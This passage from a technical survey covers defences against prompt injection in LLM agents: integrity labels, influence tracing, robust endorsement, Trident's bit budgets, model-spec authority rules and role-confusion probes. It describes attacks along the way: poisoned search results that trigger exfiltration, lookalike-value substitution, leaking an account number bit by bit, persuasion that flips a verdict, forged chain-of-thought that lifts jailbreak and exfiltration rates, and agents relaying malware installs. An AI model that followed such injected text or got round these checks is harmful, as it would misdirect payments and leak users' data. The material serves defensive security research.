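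In tests on four open models, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and correctly dropped 44–66% of the inputs that had no influence on the output. The best competing method for each model dropped 22–38%. Only 12–14% of inputs had no influence, so Sightline removed the labels of roughly 5–9% of all inputs. The benefit depends on how often the untrusted input is one of those.

Xu and colleagues also tried Sightline on tool calls from an AgentDojo agent under attack, this time allowing a 5% miss rate. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked consequential calls labeled untrusted stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

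### Graded labels

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes influence in words instead of scores. It presents PRISM, which sorts the ways an input can reach a model's output into 25 categories, such as "fragment copy", "translation" and "binary decision". The team developed these categories from 8,119 input-output pairs. Three models from different companies label each pair, receive each other's reasons, and keep the categories that at least two of them support.

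Behind the categories are five levels of how much of the input survives. These could serve as a graded label, with more detail than T or U:

| Level | What survives | Example with the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The exact words | The account 7731 in a payment request |
| 3 | The meaning, in other words | A reworded memo line |
| 2 | The main points | The summary, output (a) |
| 1 | A decision, score or category | The yes/no answer, output (b) |
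| 0 | Nothing visible | A payment that uses only company records |

A low level limits what an attacker can express, because little information got through, but it doesn't limit the harm. A level-1 "yes" can release $1,840, while a level-4 quotation on a clerk's screen may do nothing. A policy therefore has to consider both the level and the sink. A company might accept level 1 for choosing a queue and level 3 for a memo line, but only level 0 for an account number.

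The form of the output also matters. PRISM's evaluation included 353 cases in which a program passed model output to a dangerous function, such as one that runs code. Reviewers judged whether someone who controlled a particular input could get content through to that function. They judged this possible in 7 of 8 cases where the input shaped a shell command, 52 of 61 where it shaped program code, and even 4 of 20 where the model only made a yes/no decision.

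Labels can also track something other than influence. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a label with one part for reliability and another for age, where the join takes the worse value of each part separately. The company's vendor record could then be labeled trusted but two years old, and the payment call could require a fresh check of the account.

PRISM can also reduce a label to "reached the output" or "did not". On the 353 cases, its best version found 93.6% of the dangerous flows (recall), and 72.5% of its warnings were correct (precision). The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, was 81.7%. The cautious rule, which treats every input as influential, found every dangerous flow, but only 31.2% of its warnings were correct, for an F1 of 47.5%.

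PRISM's soundness claim is that, if the labels are right, it never drops an input that reached the output. But the labels come from models, and nothing in the method prevents those models from making a mistake.

### Tracing an action after the run

A company that discovers a payment to 7731 needs to know which document led to it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint for this kind of investigation. It works from the log of a finished run, including the model's written reasoning, and looks for three kinds of connection between an outside source and a consequential action:

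- **Content.** The source's words or meaning appear in the action. NeuroTaint compares wording and also meaning, so it can match a paraphrase.
- **Control.** The source changed which action the agent took, but none of its text appears there. NeuroTaint removes or replaces the source and asks whether the agent would still have acted the same way.
- **Delayed reuse.** The agent saved the material and used it in a later session. NeuroTaint keeps the material's origin with the saved copy.

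In one test case, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent does so. The submitted text contains nothing from the search result except the address, so a check for copied content would find little. But the agent would not have made the call without the poisoned result.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES.

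This does not show that NeuroTaint protects an agent better than FIDES. According to Cai and colleagues, the baseline misses cases where a source changes the agent's choice of action. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it would label such a call U, because it bases every call's label on everything the planner has read. TaintBench also rewards identifying the right source, whereas FIDES only has to detect that some untrusted source could have influenced the call. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the three connections that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, which further favours their system.

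NeuroTaint is not guaranteed to find every connection. It gives each connection it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a person decides whether the flow was harmful.

### When to act on an influence estimate

People who favour the cautious rule argue that attackers could also fool an estimate of influence. The strongest evidence for this comes from Xu and colleagues, who prove in their work on Sightline that an input can receive almost no attention and still decide the output. They found no such case among 11,746 real influences in one model, but those inputs weren't written to evade detection. The attacks in AgentDojo were designed to hijack agents, not to evade Sightline.

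The statistical guarantee doesn't settle this either, because it holds only if new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write one that doesn't. Even if the 1% miss rate held for hostile invoices and misses were independent, an attacker who hijacked the model 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of escaping the label at least once.

But the cautious rule makes an agent much less useful, as the simple planner's results on AgentDojo showed. A company that can't accept this may switch the checks off, which is worse than a 1% miss rate.

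Answering again avoids most of this conflict because its label doesn't depend on the estimate. It should be the only one of these methods that can give an output a T label for a payment call. But it doesn't help with outputs that need the untrusted document. Narrowing can't turn the yes/no answer about the invoice into trusted data, because the model has to read the invoice to compare it with a purchase order.

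Scores are safer when they can only add restrictions. If a high score triggers an extra check and a low score changes nothing, an attacker who manipulates the score can still do only what the ordinary rules allow. Scores can also help the person who approves exceptions. A clerk who sees a payment request for 7731 beside the highlighted invoice line that produced it is more likely to notice the problem than one who sees only an "approve" button. For actions that are easy to reverse, such as adding a calendar entry, a company might reasonably let Sightline remove labels and accept the occasional miss.

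The methods also differ in speed and in what they need from the model. Both GIF and Sightline can use an open model in place of a closed one, with little loss of accuracy in their tests.

| Method | Access needed | Time or cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering again from trusted documents | Token probabilities for the test; none if the test is skipped | A scoring pass and a second answer, with two labels | Live, including at sinks that require T |
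| Sightline | Attention weights, or an open model as a stand-in | 0.12–0.20 seconds per call, or about 2% more generation time | Live, for extra checks and reversible actions |
| GIF | Gradients, or a small open model as a stand-in | 7 to 14 times as long as Sightline, by Xu and colleagues' measurements | Selecting evidence for a reviewer, live or afterwards |
| PRISM | Prompt and output only | About 13 seconds and 4 cents per input for each labelling model, by the same measurements | Testing a program before release; auditing |
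| NeuroTaint | Full log, including the model's reasoning | 0.25 seconds per unit of the run, on average | Auditing |

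## Raising an output from untrusted to trusted

Narrowing cannot give a T label to an output that depends on the invoice itself, such as the yes/no answer (b). If the company still wants a program to act on that output, it can use *endorsement*, a deliberate step that changes a value's label from U to T under a fixed rule. Endorsement is the riskiest operation in a labelling scheme because the checks at the sinks no longer stop an endorsed value. A rule such as "endorse anything that has the form of an account number" would let 7731 through.

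### Robust endorsement

The usual standard for such a rule is *robust endorsement*. An attacker who controls the value may be able to make the endorsement fail, but must not be able to pass a value of their own choice. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, take the idea from earlier work on programming languages by Zdancewic and Myers and turn it into a procedure:

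1. A component that never sees the value works out what an acceptable value would be, using trusted sources only. The result may be a single value, a short list or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code compares the value with that expectation. No model takes part. If the two match, the value becomes T.

The vendor record gives 4402 as the expected account for output (c). The invoice's 7731 doesn't match, so it stays untrusted. Whoever wrote the invoice could have put any number there, but only the account the company would have paid anyway passes the check, so the sender can delay the payment but can't redirect it.

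Taking 4402 directly from the vendor record is simpler here. Endorsement is more useful when the trusted sources describe the right value but don't include it.

### Checking against an independent source

Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal. The agent finds the name termcolor in a forum post, so the name is untrusted (U). Asking a second model whether termcolor is the right package isn't a robust check, because that model has to read the name, which an attacker can write. For example, the attacker could supply the name this-is-the-right-package, followed by further instructions, as a prompt injection against the second model.

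In their system, SA-CUA, the planning model can instead supply the name from information it had before the task began, or the program can look it up in a curated registry. Code then checks that the names match exactly. A recipient has to match an entry in the user's contact book, and a file has to appear in a trusted listing. For a shell command, a parser splits the command into its program, options and arguments and checks each part separately. It rejects anything it can't parse, such as a loop. Filtering by character would not be enough, because the characters needed for an installation command can also form one that deletes a bank statement.

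Robust endorsement guarantees that the attacker did not shape the expectation, but the expectation can still be wrong. Models tend to invent certain package names. If the planning model supplies one of them as the expected name, an attacker who has registered it can mention it in a forum and pass the comparison. An approved list is therefore a better source of expected names than a model's memory. Because some tasks had no other source to check against, Seip and colleagues made a similar compromise and treated GitHub as a reference, even though outsiders can publish there.

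SA-CUA operates a computer through screenshots and hides every part of the screen that its rules do not mark as trusted. Its developers wrote 78 tasks in which an attacker replaces a required value with another of the same type, such as a lookalike email address. The table shows results with GPT-5.6-Luna. CaMeL-CUA adapts CaMeL to computer use.

| | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
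| Attacks that succeeded, replaced-value tasks | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced-value tasks completed | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| Harmless desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA completed more of the attacked tasks than the unprotected agent because an agent that adopts the attacker's value usually fails the user's task too. On harmless tasks, it completed a third to a half fewer than the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks depend on facts that no second source can confirm, such as the condition of a used laptop that only the seller describes. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens, even with caching.

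A better model can only partly replace these checks. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks against Anthropic's models with the default safeguards on. None worked on Claude Opus 5, but two worked on Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an address resembling a colleague's. Checking the address against a contact book stops that attack with any model.

### Restricting the answer

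Where no independent source exists, the company can limit what the answer can be. FIDES does this with constrained decoding, which forces the quarantined model's output into a type the planner has specified. It orders the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A label then has two parts, one for integrity and one for type. The yes/no answer (b) gets (U, bool), while the summary (a) gets (U, string). A policy may accept (U, bool) at a sink that would reject (U, string), because the outsider contributed at most one bit. The policy in effect endorses the answer, even though the label still contains a U. FIDES's own evaluation on AgentDojo did not use this exception.

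Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, go further and let the planning model read restricted answers directly. They allow four types (whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list) because none of them can contain an instruction. In their shopping agent, the planner never sees customer reviews. The quarantined model reads each review and returns numbers, including a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product. Lists must be short because a long list of numbers could encode text. They report that attack success fell to zero in three case studies (shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing bugs) and that the agents remained useful in each.

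That result covers only attacks that change the agent's task. Jacob and colleagues place misleading inputs out of scope, so a fake review that earns a 10 doesn't count as an attack. Their types would not protect the payment call either. An account number contains no instruction, and as a whole number it fits one of the permitted types.

Counting bits gives a more exact limit. A choice among k options carries log₂ k bits, so a yes/no answer carries 1 bit and a choice among eight carries 3. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit account numbers, so specifying one takes

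log₂ 10¹⁶ = 16 × log₂ 10 ≈ 53.2 bits.

| Type of answer | Bits per answer | Answers needed for any 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 54 |
| One of eight options | 3 | 18 |
| One decimal digit | 3.32 | 16 |
| One of 1,000 records | 9.97 | 6 |

Twenty choices among eight options carry 60 bits, which is more than enough to encode a sixteen-digit account number. The planner would have to assemble the answers into a number, but this could plausibly happen. A planner that cannot read the account number on an invoice might ask for it one digit at a time. Each question looks harmless, but after sixteen answers the planner has the thief's account number.

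Even a single answer restricted to a list may not meet the standard for robust endorsement, because the attacker can pick any item on the list. The answer is safe to endorse only if the company would accept every item, no matter who picked it. "Which queue should this invoice join?" probably qualifies, but "Should we pay this invoice?" does not, because the sender always wants to be paid.

### Trident's budgets

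*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that adds up the bits over a whole run. Besides the planner and the quarantined model, the agent has a third model that writes the task's security policy before any model has read untrusted text. A *reference monitor*, an ordinary program, checks everything the three models produce.

Whenever the planner receives a restricted answer about untrusted data, the monitor deducts log₂ of the number of possible answers from an *influence budget*, β, regardless of which answer comes back. The monitor also deducts one bit from a *feedback budget*, σ, whenever untrusted data might have affected whether a query or tool call succeeded, because the planner can get information from the success or failure. When either budget runs out, the monitor blocks further requests that would draw on it.

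The budgets limit how many different courses of action an attacker can bring about. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions are all held constant, then

number of possible runs ≤ 2^(β+σ),

where two runs count as different if the planner's requests, the replies or the executed calls differ. With both budgets at zero, no planted text can change what the agent does. With 10 bits in total, an attacker can choose among at most 1,024 runs. The bound holds even when each question depends on earlier answers, because it counts whole sequences. It puts no limit on how bad the worst of those runs is.

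*Trident*'s example resembles the one used here, a caterer's invoice that arrives by email. The planner requests two facts about the email: whether it contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three vendors on file sent it (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits). It never receives the amount. The program then looks up the vendor's record, and the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to the account listed there. A line planted in the email cannot redirect the payment to a new account, because the payment rule accepts an account only from a vendor record.

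Letting the planner read an answer does not make the data trusted. The budgets control what influences the plan, and ordinary integrity labels still control what goes into each argument of a call. In *Trident*'s example, no trusted record contains the amount, so the policy accepts an untrusted amount below the cap. A dishonest caterer could therefore bill $5,000. The company with the $1,840 invoice has a purchase order, so it can require the amount to be exactly $1,840.

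*Trident* introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks to test its design. In nearly all of them, part of the agent's plan depends on the same content that carries the attack. The table compares Trident with an undefended agent and with FIDES on this benchmark. The attack rates assume that a person approves every request.

| | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
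|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

On AgentDojo, Trident completed 64–84% of attacked tasks across four models. With every request approved, at most 0.1% of attacks succeeded. A run on the new benchmark cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most $0.045 for the undefended agent. The developers chose old models because newer ones resist the benchmark's attacks without help.

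This security came from hiding the text, the policies and the approvals. The budgets contributed nothing because the developers set them too high to matter. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, fewer than it takes to encode an account number. When the developers replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, completion fell from 54.2% to 49.0% and attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%. The budgets are best seen as a backstop against a planner that asks too many questions.

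### Tests and proof checkers

A mechanical check can establish a property of an output regardless of who wrote it. Proofs are the clearest case. *Trident*'s developers used Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to help refine their security proofs and to write them in the language of the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the models that helped write the proof. If an attacker had tampered with those models, the worst result would have been a proof that Lean rejected.

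This meets the standard for robust endorsement as long as trusted people control the statement to be proved. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it can prove something weaker than the company wanted. People therefore have to read the theorem and its definitions, though they can skip the proof. They also have to check whether the theorem applies to the program that actually runs. *Trident*'s main theorems describe a mathematical model of the monitor, and the developers separately verified only selected parts of the Python program that runs.

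Tests give weaker evidence because they cover only the cases somebody tried. A program can pass every test and still misbehave on a particular date or for a particular customer, and an attacker who can see the tests can write such a program. Tests can support an endorsement only if a trusted person wrote them and the program under test cannot change them.

A mechanical check may establish only a narrow fact. For example, code can confirm that the invoice and the purchase order both list $1,840. A sender who knows the order can make that check pass, but gains only the sum the company had agreed to pay. The match doesn't show that the caterer delivered any food. Before the company automates the decision to pay, it also needs a trusted record of the delivery, such as an entry by the staff member who received it.

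### Human approval

Most designs fall back on a person to endorse outputs that no program can check. There is little evidence about how well this works for agents, because evaluations tend to assume a reviewer's behaviour instead of measuring it, as Kolluri and colleagues did. *Trident* reports that no attack on the new benchmark succeeds if the reviewer rejects every request that shows the attacker's call. If the reviewer approves everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeed, depending on the model. *Trident* calculates that a reviewer who wrongly approved one malicious request in ten would let through at most 0.6% of attacks. The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption, and a tired reviewer could do much worse.

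Fatigue, which Seip and colleagues also warn about, is a particular worry because malicious requests are rare. *Trident* reports about one request per attacked run, and only 5.7–8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's call. Suppose that in an ordinary office only one run in 1,000 contains an attack, and that each run still produces about one request. By *Trident*'s figures, a reviewer sees the attacker's call in 6.7% of attacked runs, so a clerk would see a malicious request about once in 15,000 and would almost always be right to approve without looking.

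The content of the request can also mislead the reviewer. The most effective attack on Trident presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for, so the request looked like the one the user expected. When every request was approved, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time with GPT-4.1. An invoice with the line "our bank details have changed" works the same way. Like the second model that reads the package name, a clerk who approves 7731 after reading that line is relying on evidence from the person under suspicion. The clerk can get independent evidence by calling the number on file.

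Several features of Trident reduce the reliance on an attentive clerk:

- The monitor does not ask about calls whose inputs are all trusted.
- The request shows every argument of the exact call, with its label.
- An approval covers that call once and grants no lasting permission.
- An administrator's *root policy* sets limits that no approval can override.

The last of these matters most for payments. In *Trident*'s example, a payment to the account in the email breaks the root policy, so the monitor blocks it without sending the clerk a request. If the caterer really has changed banks, finance staff have to update the vendor record first. FIDES with approvals has no such limit. Its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from then on the reviewer was the only protection.

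### Limits on the endorsement step

An attacker who cannot pass a value through an endorsement rule may try to trigger an endorsement of their own. This could happen in agents that run model-written code, since a planted line might get the model to write a command that endorses 7731.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, deal with this in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. The language has an `endorse` command, and the integrity label of its result is

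pc ⊔ target,

where "target" is the label the command asks for and pc is the program-counter label, which records what influenced the decision to run this piece of code. If a model writes the code after reading the invoice, pc is U, and U ⊔ T = U. The command runs but changes nothing. If the model writes the code from the clerk's request alone, pc is T and the endorsement works.

A chain of endorsements can get round this rule. Suppose a trusted program endorses a summary of the invoice and then gives the summary to a model that writes more code. The model's context now counts as T, so any endorsement in the new code has full effect, even though the sender of the invoice may have influenced what it endorses. Garby and colleagues address this by adding an extra mark to every endorsed value, which spreads to anything made from it. Programs written by the model may use only a restricted version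 of `endorse`, which stops the program if the value already carries the mark. They have not yet proved exactly what this guarantees. They did prove, in Lean, that no use of `endorse` can leak a secret, but the proof does not limit the damage a bad endorsement can do to integrity.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori, written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of task runs, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies switched on. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the user's task gave the agent no reason to use the tools the attacker needed, so the fairer figure is two out of 423. When they removed endorsement, completion fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. The suite has only 16 tasks, so those differences are within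 the margin of error.

In both successful attacks, the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Randori's plan endorses whatever account the file contains, which fails the standard for robust endorsement. Garby and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user chose to trust the file and the endorsement only records that choice. By the same reasoning, if the clerk says "pay the account on the invoice", the agent would send $1,840 to account 7731. A company can allow this, but it should recognise that it is trusting the sender without checking anything.

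Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, add a different safeguard: an administrator has to declare in advance how far each way of changing or overriding a label can go. Their system has three:

- A *cast* gives a label to data from a tool that nobody has labelled yet. Each cast has a ceiling, the most trusted label it may assign. If the ceiling for incoming email is U, a classifier that makes a mistake cannot turn an email into T. A cast also cannot improve a label that is already known.
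- A *sanitizer* produces a cleaned version of some data. Its declaration states which labels it accepts and which it may give.
- An *authority*, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, approves one exact call within declared limits. The approval changes no labels and expires when the call runs.

The agent can also open a temporary branch of the conversation, read a web page there and bring back only a few restricted fields. Kravchenko and colleagues note that checking these fields confirms the format of an answer, not its truth. The fields remain untrusted unless the administrator has separately declared that they may become trusted.

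In the team's tests, no attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 64–77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and 87–91% on Bench-Corp, the team's own set of 20 office scenarios. Two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% on Bench-Corp and let 26–35% of attacks succeed. That comparison is weak evidence about FIDES, because the policies the team gave it left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as rules about a message's exact recipient. The tests with parts of APPA removed are more informative. Completion on Bench-Corp fell to 35.0% without the component that works out how a blocked call could become permissible, and to 56.5% without the temporary branches. Still, no attack succeeded, so these mechanisms help the agent finish its work but don't account for its security.

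### Verdicts changed by persuasion

Ceilings and budgets control how an answer crosses from U to T. They can't tell whether the answer is the one an honest reading would have produced. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's question, d the document the model must read, and J(q, d) its verdict. Let δ be added text that should make no difference to a correct reader. Judgment integrity requires

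J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where d ⊕ δ is the document with the text added. Their example is a model that reviews scientific papers. A submission contains a sentence claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. The sentence contains no instruction, so there is no injected command to detect, but the model may still give the paper a higher score.

The strongest objection to endorsing restricted answers is that an attacker can still influence which answer the model gives. Suppose a dishonest caterer bills for cheaper dishes than the company ordered and adds a note that such substitutions are normal in the trade. The quarantined model reads the note and answers "yes, the invoice matches". The answer has the right type and, at one bit, fits within any limit on the number of bits disclosed. *Trident* acknowledges that a single disclosed bit can select a harmful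 action if the policy permits that action.

Hiding the document doesn't help, because the judgment has to be based on it. Qu and colleagues graded eleven defences and found that five partly protect judgment integrity and six, including CaMeL, don't protect it at all. They ran no attacks of their own, so their paper doesn't show how often this kind of persuasion works on current models.

The property is also hard to test, since someone has to decide which text should make no difference. It would not be enough by itself either, because a forged invoice with the right dishes and the right total would convince even a perfect reader.

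A company can still use the verdict if "no" stops the payment and sends the invoice to a clerk, while "yes" only lets the invoice go on to the other checks. Those checks compare the amount with the purchase order, take the account from the vendor record and look for a record of the delivery. A caterer who gets the model to answer "yes" then gains only what those checks would have allowed anyway, so the company never has to label the verdict T.

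## Model output that another model reads: history, reasoning and subagents

Ordinary code that receives a model's answer can check it against a fixed requirement and reject it. A second model gives no such protection, because the answer becomes part of its context and can affect anything that model writes next.

Models often read text written by models. At each step of an agent's loop, the model rereads its own earlier replies. Many models also write out their *reasoning*, or chain of thought, before they answer, and then base the answer on it. In larger systems, an *orchestrator* divides a task among *subagents*, which are separate model calls with their own contexts, and reads what they send back. OpenAI offers developers a beta version of this, in which a root agent can start a tree of subagents that share its model and tools and exchange messages.

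### Using a report without obeying it

Suppose the company splits its invoice assistant into an orchestrator and a subagent. The subagent reads the caterer's email and reports that the total is $1,840, that the account ends in 7731, and that the sender wants the money today. The orchestrator could treat the sender's wish as information and pass it on to the clerk, or treat it as an instruction and pay.

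The difference is one of *authority*, meaning whether the model should follow instructions in a text. An integrity label instead records who could have influenced the text. A model that follows only the clerk's instructions still needs the label, because it can copy 7731 from the invoice into a payment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Assistant messages, which normally contain the model's own earlier replies, rank last with "No Authority", as do tool results and quoted text. The model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-ranking instruction tells it to follow them. It also should not let its own earlier messages change how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

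One reason to deny authority to the model's own words is that the "assistant" role does not prove that the model wrote the message. The application fills in the role, and OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that its model never generated. Developers can use this legitimately, for example to show the model a good reply, but anyone else who can edit the stored conversation can also add such messages. Suppose the company opened its assistant to suppliers through a web page that keeps the conversation in the visitor's browser and sends it all back at each turn. A visitor could then add an assistant message stating that account 7731 had passed every check. The company can prevent this by keeping the history on its own server.

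The "user" role is no better evidence of who wrote the text. OpenAI uses it for input from end users and as a catch-all for data it wants to give the model. Users also paste in text they haven't read carefully. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user before it does anything that could have serious consequences.

OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. The new version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". It also points out a new note that a model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, the new version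 adds a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. OpenAI still acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar rules for Anthropic's models. The January 2026 text, which appears to be current, uses the word *principals* for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the companies that build on Claude (operators), and users. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as operator or user to these subagents. Their output counts as an input, like a document or a search result, and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. Claude may still judge how far to believe an input. For example, it might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault.

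Under these rules, an orchestrator's requests carry authority for its subagents, but the subagents' reports carry none for the orchestrator. The integrity label depends only on what each writer had read:

| Text | Authority for the model that reads it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's own request | Yes | T |
| Clerk's request with part of the email pasted in | Yes, but the model should ask if in doubt | U |
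| Subagent's report on the purchase order | None | T |
| Subagent's report on the emailed invoice | None | U |
| Orchestrator's request to a subagent, before reading anything from outside | Yes | T |
| Orchestrator's request to a subagent, after reading the emailed invoice | Yes | U |

The last row describes the dangerous case. A subagent that follows the rules may still carry out a request that an outsider shaped, because the request comes from its principal.

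### How models judge who wrote a text

Rules about authority work only if the model can tell whose text it is reading. The application marks the start and end of each message with *role tags*, which the model can see. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use these tags to identify the source of a message.

Their main tool is the *role probe*. As a model reads, it computes a list of numbers for each token, its internal state, and a probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from that state. Real conversations make poor training material for such a probe. User messages tend to sound like questions and reasoning tends to sound like analysis, so the probe could learn the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text and placed each passage inside five kinds of tag in turn: system,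 user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained the probe to name the tag. The words were the same every time, so only the tag's effect on the internal state could give the answer. For a token t with internal state hₜ, the score for reasoning is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ),

the probability the probe gives to the token being part of the model's own reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" work the same way for user text and tool results.

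Ye and colleagues first ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe had learned only from tags but was responding to style, so the model seems to represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in almost the same way.

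The pattern also held for user text. In four open-weight models, messages in the style of a user scored 76–88% on Userness and at most 20% on Toolness, even inside tool tags. Hostile instructions reach an agent in the same form, as user-like text inside a tool result.

To test whether this matters for security, the team wrote *forged reasoning*, which is text that imitates the target model's reasoning and argues for what the attacker wants. They placed it in user messages and in a web page that an agent had to summarise. In the web-page test, the attack succeeded if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server.

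| Test | Success without forged reasoning | Success with forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat, two gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4% | Over 80% |
| Harmful requests in chat, three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent with a file of secrets | 0–2%, but 26% for gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

Ye and colleagues then had another model reword the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the features typical of the target's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%. A less convincing argument is unlikely to explain the drop, because forgeries with absurd arguments succeeded almost as often (60%) as those with plausible ones (63%). The probe results also suggest that the removed features mattered. CoTness averaged 79% for forged reasoning, 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries.

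The last experiment used ordinary planted instructions with no forged reasoning. The team put one fixed command into 212 templates that presented its source in different ways, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent. The success rate was 2% where the command scored lowest on Userness and 70% where it scored highest. The team measured these scores before the model generated any tokens. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness, so a false statement about authorship worked much like a real tag. Because the templates differ in wording, something other than Userness could explain the link with success, but Userness still predicted success among templates that named the same role.

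The longer a developer's system prompt is, the less its later tokens register as system text, and inserting extra system tags did not change this. A payment rule near the end of a long prompt may therefore influence the model less than its author expects.

The probe results cover four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks targeted OpenAI models from 2025. Larger and newer models may do better. For a company building an assistant, the important finding is that a model can receive the correct tag and still rely on the text's style.

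### Requests from another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models are more obedient to other agents than to people or documents. They gave 18 models, all available by July 2025, access to a computer's command line and tried to get each one to install malware. The harmful request reached the model by three routes:

| Route | Models that ran it |
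|---|---|
| Directly in the prompt | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| In a document the agent retrieved | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| From another agent | 100% (18 of 18) |

On the last route, one agent dealt with the user and the outside world. It retrieved the poisoned document and passed the request to a second agent, which carried it out without seeing the document or the user.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the evidence is weaker than the 100% failure rate suggests. Almost every model also failed on the other routes, so the conclusion rests on the one model that resisted the direct request and the three that resisted the document. The percentages are also of models, not attempts, so they don't show how reliably each attack worked.

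It is also unclear whether the second agent broke the rules on authority. All its instructions came from the first agent, which under Anthropic's rules would be its operator or user. A well-behaved model should refuse to install malware for anybody, but a request for a payment subagent to send $1,840 to 7731 looks like ordinary work. The only sign of trouble is that the agent making the request had read an outsider's email, and the subagent cannot see that.

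### How far training helps

Developers train their models to respect roles, and the models resist familiar attacks well. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, ordinary planted instructions mostly failed. The newer Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 also did well in the 2026 tests by Seip and colleagues and by CAISI.

A model could resist prompt injection in two ways. It could recognise that a web page is a tool result and ignore any command there, however the attacker phrases it. Or it could have learned what common attacks look like, which is little help against a new one. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on recognising common attacks, because models that ignored ordinary injections failed more than half the time once the attacker added forged reasoning. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to separate roles taught it to rely on where a text appeared, a shortcut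 that an attacker might exploit. GLM-5.2's weaker resistance to attacks tailored to it also fits this explanation.

A low success rate for known attacks therefore doesn't establish that a model follows roles. It would be better evidence if the model's internal state stayed close to the true role when the text's style suggested a different one. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to test new defences this way.

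### Keeping the label in software

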